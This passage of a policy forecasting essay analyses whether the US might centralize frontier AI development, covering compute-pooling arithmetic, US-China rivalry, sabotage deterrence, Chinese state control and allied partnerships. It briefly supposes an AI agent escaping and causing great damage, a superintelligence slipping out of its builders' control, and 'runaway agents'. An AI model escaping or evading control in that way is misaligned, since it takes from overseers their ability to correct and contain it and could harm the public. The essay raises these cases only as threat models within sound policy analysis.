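The companies themselves now want tougher rules. On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training runs and releases. He also proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories and waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become, with each company proving its safeguards before going further. The authority to block training would not by itself bring any developer to level A.

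David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". He said that large companies could afford such rules but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. The objection is reasonable for small models, but a law could cover only the largest training runs. Sacks's view matters for the forecast because his council is preparing a study of AI risks for the Force.

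The best security argument for centralization is that competition makes companies careless. A single project would have no domestic competitor about to overtake it. A commenter on Forethought's analysis compared each new AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some dangerous balls. Each additional project adds a draw, and drawing even one dangerous ball could be catastrophic.

The risk depends on how many dangerous systems people train, and one well-funded project could train as many as three companies do. A regulator could also limit the number of training runs without owning the companies. Centralizing to limit dangerous training makes sense only if a regulator can't enforce its limits, perhaps because companies hide their training or officials lack the expertise to judge it.

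### Military need

The armed forces can usually buy the AI they want without taking over a developer. When Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude, the Pentagon excluded the company instead of taking it over, and other developers remained willing to sell. In November 2026, Zvi noted a new partnership between OpenAI and NATO. One company's refusal is only an inconvenience to the military as long as several companies have similar models.

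The military would have a stronger reason to take control if every leading developer refused the same work, or if only one had a model good enough for it. Either situation could lead to level A, because commanding one developer, willing or not, would be enough to get the model. Military need alone would justify level B only if the job required more chips and researchers than any one company has, or if commanders wanted to deny the best models to everyone else.

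### Whether the government would act in time

Even a government with good reasons to centralize might act too late. Some participants in the 2025 workshop warned that AIR-10 might arrive before officials could organize a project, and without causing much alarm in Washington. The decisive change could happen inside a company, on models that outsiders have never used. In mid-November 2026, Zvi wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

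The government can stop something much faster than it can build something. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable on the day the order arrived, while the effort to arrange cooperation among munitions makers lasted nine months.

Suppose a company's AI starts making its research ten times faster in March. Officials learn about it in May and need nine months to set up a joint project. When the project opens in February, the company has had 11 months at the faster pace, equal to about nine years at the old one. These figures are invented, and the pace might not hold, but a project that started so late would have little influence over the decisive model.

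A government that acts late could still take the finished model. That alone would not be centralization, and if the model already gave officials what they wanted, they might see little point in also taking control of the developers' further training.

Better information would help the government act sooner. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments introduce reporting requirements now and protect employees who warn them about dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that teams in a national project report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a dangerous ability from a set list. A regulator could require the same of private companies. Hastings-Woodhouse also describes an emergency intelligence network from 1959 that cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster warnings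 would make a timely takeover more feasible, but would also give milder measures a better chance of working.

Others expect a disaster to make the government move quickly. Aschenbrenner cites the sudden response to Covid. Even without a disaster, AI policy has changed faster than many people expected. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the previous administration's safety-testing rules, and by June 2026 it was blocking access to a model on security grounds. Yet Congress had passed no new law by the end of November, more than four months after the Hugging Face attack and eleven weeks after Amodei first called for outside oversight.

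Whether a disaster leads to centralization depends as much on its kind as on its size. If an agent escaped and caused great damage, officials would probably halt training first. If terrorists used a public model, officials would restrict access to similar ones. The event most likely to lead to centralization is a proven theft of a frontier model by a hostile state, followed by serious harm, because it would discredit the companies' security and give officials a reason to move their researchers and models to guarded sites. The theft and harm would also have to happen early enough for the government to build a project before a company finished the decisive model.

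## Weighing pressure from rivals and allies

If Chinese developers caught up without stealing American technology, American officials might still decide that separate companies could no longer keep the country ahead, which would make centralization more likely. Advocates of a national project most often cite the fear of losing to China, which also lay behind the congressional commission's call for one. Opponents reply that a project would provoke China, or that competing companies move faster than a single project would.

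Trump has so far treated rivalry with China as a reason to leave developers alone. When he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead over China in AI models is short. jhallard, the former laboratory engineer, put it at about seven months in early 2026, and Schneier and Sanders describe Chinese models as only a few months behind.

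The lead in chips is probably longer. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was trying to build its own chips but was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under license is the H200, a second-tier chip. Bessent was defending the administration's export policy, so he may have overstated the lead.

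China is ahead of the United States in electricity, which data centers need in large amounts. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, write that China is expanding power generation five times as fast as the United States and planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

People draw opposite conclusions from this mixture. Bessent thinks American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he wants to protect that lead with chip restrictions. Chessen and Martell warn that a Manhattan-style project would help start a race to build very large things, which China does well. They prefer an open, civilian program modeled on Apollo that would pay for safety research, energy, data and the spread of AI through the economy. Their program would not put any developer's training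 under government command, so it would not reach even level A.

A seven-month lead makes officials want to hurry, but merging the laboratories could erase that lead if it slowed them down. Export controls don't carry this risk, which helps explain why the US government keeps using them. The Commerce Department tightened them again on November 16, and the new rules also cover overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

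### What pooling would gain

The case for a single project rests largely on computing power, because a project that combined several companies' chips could train a larger model than any one company could. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated this gain in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They assumed the government starts the project, consolidates private computing power and spends as large a share of national output as the Manhattan or Apollo program did at its peak.

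Their calculation starts from the money. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8 percent of US output, which would be $244 billion a year now. If the project spent that much for three years and then used all its chips for a 100-day training run, the run would contain

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations.

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chips giving 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second at the start, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The chips do useful work 40 percent of the time, and less precise arithmetic doubles their speed.

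As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales to American companies and assumed that one project held nearly all of those chips, which gave 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the largest training run known in mid-2025 and 10,000 times GPT-4's. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this power, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority.

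An earlier Epoch report examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year and reach roughly this scale by the end of the decade. The project would reach that scale by the end of 2027, about two years early. Pooling computing power without extra money would make training runs of a given size possible about one year sooner, since the largest project would have four or five times as much computing power as before.

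Berg and Ho conclude that the project would cost less per year, as a share of national output, than NASA did during Apollo. The comparison depends on whether Apollo's cost includes all of NASA's spending or only the Apollo program's. Chessen and Martell put Apollo and the Manhattan Project at about 0.4 percent each, half the share that Berg and Ho use for NASA as a whole.

Private spending has since overtaken all these figures. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is about 2.4 percent of US output, or three times NASA's peak share. Some of the money pays for data centers abroad and for equipment that serves ordinary cloud customers. Even if only a third of it bought AI computing power in the United States, the four companies would be spending as much as Berg and Ho's whole project.

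Public money therefore adds less than in their estimate. If the government added $244 billion a year to the $725 billion, total spending would rise by a third, a gain of about two and a half months at fourfold annual growth. If only a third of the private spending is relevant, the public money would double it and gain six months. Both figures assume that chipmakers could fill the extra orders. If they couldn't, the money would mostly raise chip prices.

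Pooling is still worth something, but how much depends on how many developers join. If computing power grows fourfold a year and the project has k times as much as the largest developer had alone, then

years gained = log k / log 4.

| Equal developers in the project | Computing power compared with one developer | Training scale brought forward by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 6 months |
| 3 | 3 times | 9.5 months |
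| 4 | 4 times | 12 months |

Two developers are enough for level B, but they would get only half of the one-year gain that Berg and Ho expect from pooling. The project would also have to take chips away from paying customers to get the full benefit.

Berg and Ho give several reasons why even these gains might not appear. Very large training runs need smaller experiments first, which take time however many chips a project has. They think this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took more time and work than OpenAI expected. A war over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, might both lead a president to start a project and cut off its hardware. Their target of late 2027 also assumed that buying would begin in 2025, so a project that started now would reach that scale later.

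### Whether one project would lengthen the lead

A faster American project would lengthen the US lead over China only if China didn't speed up as well. Forethought's researchers doubt that a merged project would be faster. They also think that American centralization might prompt China to centralize too, and that China might be better at it.

The arithmetic of pooling shows why this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States pools two equal developers, and that China responds by pooling four. If computing power grows equally fast in both countries, the United States gains six months and China gains twelve. A seven-month American lead would shrink to

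7 + 6 − 12 = 1 month.

The country whose developers start out more scattered gains more from centralizing them. Centralizing would not help China much if it had too few chips to compete at all, and Forethought accepts that this is one way its judgment could be wrong.

Bureaucracy could also cancel the American gain even if China did not respond. If officials, clearances and reports made the project a quarter slower than the companies had been, it would lose six months of progress over two years, which is as much as it would gain by pooling two developers.

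Barnett and Scher note that a longer lead could leave more time for caution. But Forethought's researchers point out that a government that had justified its project by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. They add that China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan.

They reject a related argument that economics will force the developers together anyway. Fewer companies can afford training as it gets more expensive, but if a frontier model earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The spending plans of 2026 fit this view, because several companies can still pay for their own data centers.

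These are reasons for a government to hesitate, but a president who expected the AI race to be decisive might dismiss them. The size of China's response is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody has seen how Beijing reacts to an American national project.

### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave another reason to hesitate in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that if one country tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would try to stop it.

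The three writers argue that if one country builds superintelligence first, it may be able to overpower the others, or it may lose control of the system and endanger everyone. A rival can't accept either outcome, but it can spoil the leader's attempt without winning the race itself. It can start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme, bomb data centers. Since each country knows the others can do this, none should make an open bid for dominance. The writers call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation of the great powers.

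By this argument, a Manhattan-style project is about the worst thing a government could build, because it makes the bid obvious and may concentrate chips and researchers in a few places that an enemy can find. Three competing companies may be doing equally dangerous work, but their purpose is less clear and their data centers are more spread out.

The main objection is that deterrence requires both sides to be able to tell when a line has been crossed. A government can detect a nuclear test, but progress in AI research may first appear in a lab's internal work. The Cairo Review observes that rapid self-improvement by AI has no clearly defined starting point and won't arrive in a single moment like the first atomic explosion in New Mexico. A rival might therefore attack a harmless project, or wait until sabotage would no longer help.

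The objection weakens the claim that sabotage would reliably prevent a race, but a national project would still be in danger, because a nervous rival with poor information might attack sooner. The threat of sabotage could also push a government toward centralization. If officials believed China might sabotage private data centers, they would have a reason to treat them as military sites and put the most important training under guard.

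### How Beijing directs its own developers

According to the Cairo Review, the Chinese government can already get much of what it wants from AI companies without nationalizing them. The Review therefore considers the assumption of many people in Washington, that Beijing could nationalize these companies overnight, partly true but mostly misleading. Companies have to file and register their models, and officials review their cybersecurity and data. The state also buys their services, allocates computing power, arranges partnerships with state-owned companies and gives informal instructions through the Communist Party.

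Beijing has good reason to stop there. China's best AI developers depend on young engineers who have other options, on open research and on paying customers. Officials can compel a company to cooperate, but a laboratory that spent its time reporting to them could fall behind. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private business in the Chinese economy. Under current plans, state companies will build large computing platforms that private developers can use.

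According to The Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in military work. Chinese military research is secret, so this is only weak evidence that they haven't been. More is known about the US, where intelligence agencies and the Pentagon use models from private laboratories, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA.

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder control.

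- One company or model becomes indispensable, and the company resists official guidance, especially on military or security work.
- A model contributes to a major cyberattack, biological misuse or political unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
- American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
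- Officials lose control over computing power because companies rent it abroad or rely on foreign investors.

Washington's new chip rules restrict the computing power that Chinese companies can rent overseas. This pushes those companies back to data centers that Beijing controls, which makes the fifth condition less likely. But the rules also threaten China's supply of computing power, which is part of the third condition.

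Even then, The Cairo Review expects Beijing to begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models, control over who gets chips and direct instructions to companies. These measures matter more to a forecaster than a change of ownership, because China could use them to reach level B while DeepSeek and Alibaba remained private. The public might not learn of it for some time. Ordinary registration rules fall well short of level B because they don't by themselves let officials order a training run.

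### How each government would read the other's move

Chinese and American analysts each see the other country as closer to centralizing AI development than it is. Chinese analysts read the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a private company's values override national security. American analysts often treat Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalized. The Cairo Review finds some truth in both readings but argues that they understate how much the two governments are struggling with the same problem.

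An American project would confirm what these Chinese analysts believe and come close to meeting the fourth condition on the list. Beijing might then order its own developers to pool their work, and American officials would cite that order as proof that they had been right to centralize. The process could equally start in China. According to The Cairo Review, the shocks that could push Washington toward taking over laboratories include a Chinese breakthrough and evidence that a rival had paired frontier models with its military in a threatening way.

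A forecaster should therefore treat the two decisions as linked. Good evidence that China had reached level B should raise the estimate for the United States, even if nothing had changed in Washington. Loose claims that Chinese laboratories are state-run shouldn't raise it, because people have made them for years and the US government hasn't taken over American developers.

A US project would not necessarily lead China to start its own. China could instead give more chips and subsidies to several competing companies, if its officials believed that competition had made those companies good. It could also gain without matching the project. When the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, it gave customers abroad a reason to consider open Chinese models, which US officials cannot switch off. A national project that kept its best models for itself would give those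 customers a stronger reason to do so.

### The US-China dialogue

Talks between the United States and China could weaken the fear that drives this process. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led it. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted a shared understanding of risks such as runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Like Clayton, he held developers responsible for what their agents do, and he said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

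Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue's subject as the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models before the next summit.

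After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

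The governments had scheduled the next session of the AI dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear from public reports whether the session took place. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin essay that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

On December 1 a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the new American rules on chips and rented computing power an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

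So far, the dialogue should lower the estimated likelihood of centralization only slightly. A working channel would make either government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack and take over its developers in a panic. But nothing the two sides have announced limits who may train a model or prevents either from starting a national project.

A stronger agreement could make centralization more or less likely. If the two governments promised to test every frontier model before release, each would need more authority over its own companies, though a regulator could hold that authority. If they promised to limit training, each would want to be sure that no domestic company was cheating. Some officials might then prefer a single project they could watch, while others would simply stop the largest training runs.

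### What allies have asked for

Allies have been asking for common rules and a say in decisions that affect them. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, recently met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing, and their joint statement supported international rules for military AI, with a role for the United Nations. Berendsen also opposed an American bill that would tighten restrictions on selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and said that Dutch export controls were for the Netherlands to decide. The Egyptian news site Elbalad, citing the South China Morning Post, also quotes John Gong, an economist at a Beijing university, as saying that Europe lacks the money, staff and energy to lead in frontier AI but doesn't want others to settle the rules without it.

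None of this is a request for an American national project, which would probably worry most allies. Forethought expects a single project to give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, because customers it turned away would have no competitor to go to. The Fable 5 order showed how this could look when it barred citizens of friendly countries along with everyone else. Some allies might respond by spending more on their own development projects.

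Most US allies have little power to stop a president who wanted to centralize American developers. The Netherlands has more than most, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that factories need to produce the most advanced chips. A US project that depended on a larger supply of those chips, and on keeping the machines out of China, would need Dutch help for years. The Dutch government could ask for guaranteed access to the project's models in return.

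## Estimating the reach over foreign developers

A US project reaches level D, in which it also takes in a foreign developer, only if that company's training comes under the American authority. The company's home government will usually have a say in that. An ally's help, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, would not be enough by itself.

How far a US project could reach depends mostly on who owns the developer and where it works.

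| Group | Owner | What the home government can do | Dependence on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned laboratories abroad, such as Google DeepMind in London | An American parent company | Review a change of control and perhaps forbid it | The parent supplies the chips, data centers and money |
| Independent companies in allied countries, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada | Founders and investors, some of them American | Block a foreign takeover | High for chips, lower for cloud services and capital |
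| Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | Mostly Chinese founders and investors, though Alibaba also has foreign shareholders | Cancel a sale and stop key staff from leaving | Partial for chips, low for cloud services and capital |

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own main AI team in 2023. The US government could therefore reach the London laboratory through Alphabet, Google's parent company in California. Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 lets ministers stop deals that transfer control of sensitive companies or technology. But if Alphabet signed a contract with the Pentagon, no British company would change hands, so the act probably would not apply. Britain has more leverage through the researchers who live there, because no American order can make them work.

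Under the workshop's test of nationality, Google DeepMind is American because Alphabet controls it, even though it is based in London. The overseas developers that are easiest for the US government to reach are those controlled by American companies, and the test counts them all as domestic. Taking over DeepMind along with the rest of Google would therefore help a project reach level B but not level D.

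### Absorbing a developer or holding it back

| Route | Effect on the developer | Where it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Absorbs it, if its training then comes under the project | Allied countries, with the home government's approval |
| Hiring away staff | Weakens it, and absorbs it only if the training team moves together | Allied countries |
| Allied partnership | Absorbs it, if the US authority commands its training | Allied countries |
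| Chips or models in return for joining | Absorbs it, if joining means giving up separate training | Allied countries short of chips |
| Denial of chips, or sanctions | Only holds it back | Mainly China |

A developer in an allied country would be cheap to buy. Investors valued France's Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, when ASML became its largest shareholder with about 11 percent. That valuation was less than 2 percent of the $1 trillion assumed earlier for OpenAI. Getting approval from the French government, which screens foreign takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI, would be harder. In 2023 it refused to let the American manufacturer Flowserve take over two French valve makers that supplied the country's nuclear industry, and the wider deal collapsed. Although that deal didn't involve AI, it shows that an ally will turn down an American buyer when it thinks its own defense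 is at stake.

If an American company bought Mistral and later joined the project, Mistral would already count as American under the workshop's test, so a two-step takeover like this would never reach level D. For forecasting, it is better to count a developer as foreign if it was foreign a year before the project took control.

Hiring a foreign developer's staff can get around a ban on buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American startup Inflection AI without buying it. Britain's competition authority treated the hiring as a merger, then cleared it. A US project could make similar offers to researchers in Paris or Toronto, but many of them might fail to get security clearances, and those who stayed behind could rebuild the team.

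Denying chips to a developer slows its training but leaves it independent. The US chip rule of November 2026 denies chips to Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if they meet reporting requirements.

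Officials can also use a license requirement to bargain. For example, they could approve chips for a foreign data center on the condition that a local developer joins an American project. The conditions in the rule's summary concern who uses the chips, and nothing in the summary requires developers to join a project. Commerce does threaten import restrictions and tighter export rules against countries that tolerate evasion.

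### How China undid the sale of Manus

The best recent evidence on purchases is Meta's failed attempt to buy Manus, a startup whose AI agent carries out tasks such as coding and market research. Manus came from China but had moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced the purchase for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China blocks Meta's AI startup deal as rivalry with U.S* (2026).

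On April 27, 2026, China's state planning commission prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in a one-line statement, issued through the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Liu (2026) reports in *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* that Meta had already integrated Manus into its internal systems and that the startup's executives had joined Meta. Manus still announced in August that it was becoming independent again, and warned that some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

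Beijing could enforce its decision partly because it had power over people as well as the company. The Financial Times reported in March that China had banned two of the co-founders from leaving the country during the investigation. According to Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns*, the parent company still had engineers and researchers in Beijing and Wuhan after the move to Singapore.

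Manus makes an AI agent and is not known for training frontier models. If Beijing would go this far to keep Manus, it would be very unlikely to let an American company buy DeepSeek. Beijing has also discouraged smaller investments. Thubron cites reports that Chinese officials were telling ByteDance, Moonshot AI and StepFun not to accept American money without approval.

This case rules out absorbing a leading Chinese developer against Beijing's wishes, whether by buying it or by hiring its staff. A US project could still recruit Chinese researchers who already live abroad, but officials worried about spies would probably clear few of them.

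### A partnership led by the United States

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a public-private partnership that allied developers might join willingly. It would bring together the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, such as France and the Netherlands. The companies would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, along with the chip companies Nvidia, ASML and TSMC.

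Belfield assumes that frontier training will become too expensive for almost any company. He thinks a run of about 10²⁹ operations is possible by 2030. It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need a data center with 5 gigawatts of electricity and tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Few companies would risk that much on one project, so governments and investors would share the cost.

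That assumption is less plausible now, because four American companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 alone. Sharing costs has become a weaker reason to bring in allies. A better reason is that they have things money can't quickly replace, such as ASML's machines, TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia.

Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter program, in which an American contractor leads and allied countries buy into different tiers. A country's tier depends on its financial contribution and determines how much technology it receives, which subcontracts its companies can bid on and how soon it gets the aircraft. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

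The US government would make the final decisions about the AI project. Allies and companies would receive notice and give advice, and they could withdraw. Belfield thinks member countries are unlikely to get a vote, because voting could lead to deadlock or leave Washington outvoted. The data centers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

The partnership would grow in steps:

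1. The governments agree on a pilot, commit money and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. The partnership builds a data center and trains one frontier model.
3. If that works, the members decide whether to pay for a larger data center and model, and face a similar decision every one to two years.
4. The remaining private and national developers join.
5. The partnership negotiates monitoring agreements with adversaries, which stay outside because of the risk of theft.

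In the fourth step, developers would join to get chips. The partnership would get the newest chips first, or eventually all of them, and resell them once it had moved to the next generation. A company that stayed out could still train smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. The project would be at level D if Mistral gave up its separate frontier training and joined, and at least two leading American developers were already in. If the partnership bought every new chip, it would also reach level C without a formal ban.

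An ally can join much earlier than its developers do. France could pay for part of the pilot and receive the model while Mistral kept working independently, and that arrangement would not count as level D. If the governments agreed to a pilot in early 2029, and the planning, the pilot and one expansion took two years each, the fourth step would not start until 2035, the year the forecast ends.

Belfield compares the partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first on five of seven properties, including safety and legitimacy, and second to a national project on security. He ranks it last on feasibility, which is a useful admission for a forecaster because he advocates the idea.

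The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent. Britain and Canada shared research and sent some of their scientists to the American project, but Belfield notes that they had no part in its decisions and that the United States denied them the bomb after the war. The precedent shows that an American project can absorb an ally's work when both face the same enemy, but it also gives today's allies reason to demand firm guarantees before handing anything over. American officials may be wary of sharing secrets with allies, because the spy Klaus Fuchs was a British citizen.

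### A program built without the United States

Allies might instead pool their resources with each other. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published at Oxford, proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The memo doesn't name the founding members, though most of the computing projects it mentions are European.

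According to the memo, bridge powers must either depend on American or Chinese models or go without and fall behind. A supplier could cut off the service, hold back its best models or copy sensitive data. Seven months after the memo appeared, the US order against Anthropic's top models gave foreign customers an example of such a cutoff.

Abecassis and colleagues assume much lower costs than Belfield does for his 2030 project. They assume that the cost of a leading training run grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, and the cost of a leading chip cluster by a factor of 1.9.

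| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

They warn that the method has serious limitations. The figures also cover only one training run and one cluster, but a developer needs many experiments and a new model every year or so to stay at the frontier. The European Union's commitments of more than €20 billion would pay for about one leading cluster at the 2028 price.

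Five planned European "gigafactories" are supposed to have at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. Their combined minimum of 500,000 is a twentieth or less of the tens of millions of H100-class chips in Belfield's plan. Newer chips would narrow the gap but not close it. The memo recommends that the partnership look for better training methods and build especially reliable models for governments and industries that can't tolerate mistakes, rather than try to match American spending. DeepSeek and Mistral have shown that a developer can get fairly close to the frontier for less money, but catching up is harder because the leading companies can copy a good method and run it on far more chips.

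Member governments would oversee the program, and appointed managers would run it day to day. The program would have fewer core research sites than members, so that enough talented people work in one place. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions.

The memo's strongest claim about talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who left their home countries decades ago and now work in California. It measures how many researchers the partnership could try to recruit, but doesn't estimate how many would come.

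The US government would still have a great deal of influence, because the partnership would need American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that ending it would require a separate investment in chipmaking. The US government could tolerate the partnership, slow it by withholding chips, or offer chips in return for a merger with its own project.

If the partnership went ahead, it would make level D less likely at first. Mistral would have another source of computing power, and European governments would have committed money and prestige to keeping it out of American control. If the partnership succeeded, it could later become attractive to the United States, which would need to negotiate with only one body instead of a dozen companies and governments. But by then the partnership would also have less need to join an American project.

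### Selling American AI to allies

The Trump administration has a policy of selling AI to allies and has shown little interest in absorbing their developers. *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes an under secretary as saying that American leadership depends on the ability to export AI to allies. The exports program offers foreign buyers packages of American chips, models, security and applications.

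The term "national champions" has two meanings in this policy. In February 2026, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* used it for partner countries' leading AI companies, which it said the Commerce Department would build into the American packages. In November, Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* used it for American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that the administration was reportedly about to select for help with sales abroad.

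That month, Commerce chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* explains that selection brings government support, not an export contract. The groups get priority in export license reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Each group's members cooperate only in selling, and the government doesn't direct their model training.

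According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, foreign companies may join a group unless they are located in China or under Chinese ownership or control. A group normally meets the program's American-content test if at least 51 percent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. A French developer could therefore supply a model or an application, but most of the hardware would be American. The French company would gain customers and keep control of its training.

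The administration presents this as a form of independence. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that no country could realistically make every part of its AI, but that "strategic autonomy" was achievable. He advised governments to adopt the best available technology "while your national champions work to develop their own", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports Standards Financing to New Global Strategies*. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the aim as letting partners build "sovereign" capabilities on American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data at home. A government that builds this way controls its data, but its supplier can still withhold future chips or models.

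For now, the United States is selling chips abroad instead of absorbing foreign developers. The sales bring in revenue, keep allies from buying Chinese systems and leave Washington able to cut off supplies, without a dispute over who owns Mistral. In November the United States also agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal's announced purpose is to export chips, which could strengthen a foreign developer as easily as tie it to the United States.

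This could change if the United States started a national project. A project that kept the best models for the government would leave the export program with weaker ones to sell, and allies would ask for a share of the project instead. Washington could then use its existing chip deals to bring in their developers. But forcing a partner's leading developer into an American project would break the promise of autonomy that the administration has been using to sell its products.

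### Which developers a project would reach

US-owned laboratories abroad are the most likely to come under a US project, because an agreement with the parent company would cover most of what they have, though the project might still lose some of their researchers. Independent developers in allied countries come next, most plausibly through a partnership that offered chips and guaranteed access to the models. A purchase is less likely, because allied governments would be protective of their own developers if the US government had just taken control of its own.

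Chinese developers are far behind both groups. Denial can slow them, but only Beijing could agree to put one under an American authority. Belfield considers even a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. The current talks between the two countries concern warnings and testing, not shared training.

The chance of level D therefore rests almost entirely on independent developers in allied countries, and a US project would gain little computing power from them. In the data that Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. By the formula used earlier for pooling, adding all of the allies' chips to all of the American ones would bring a given size of training run forward by

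log(1 + 79,000 / 1,079,000) / log 4 = 0.05 years,

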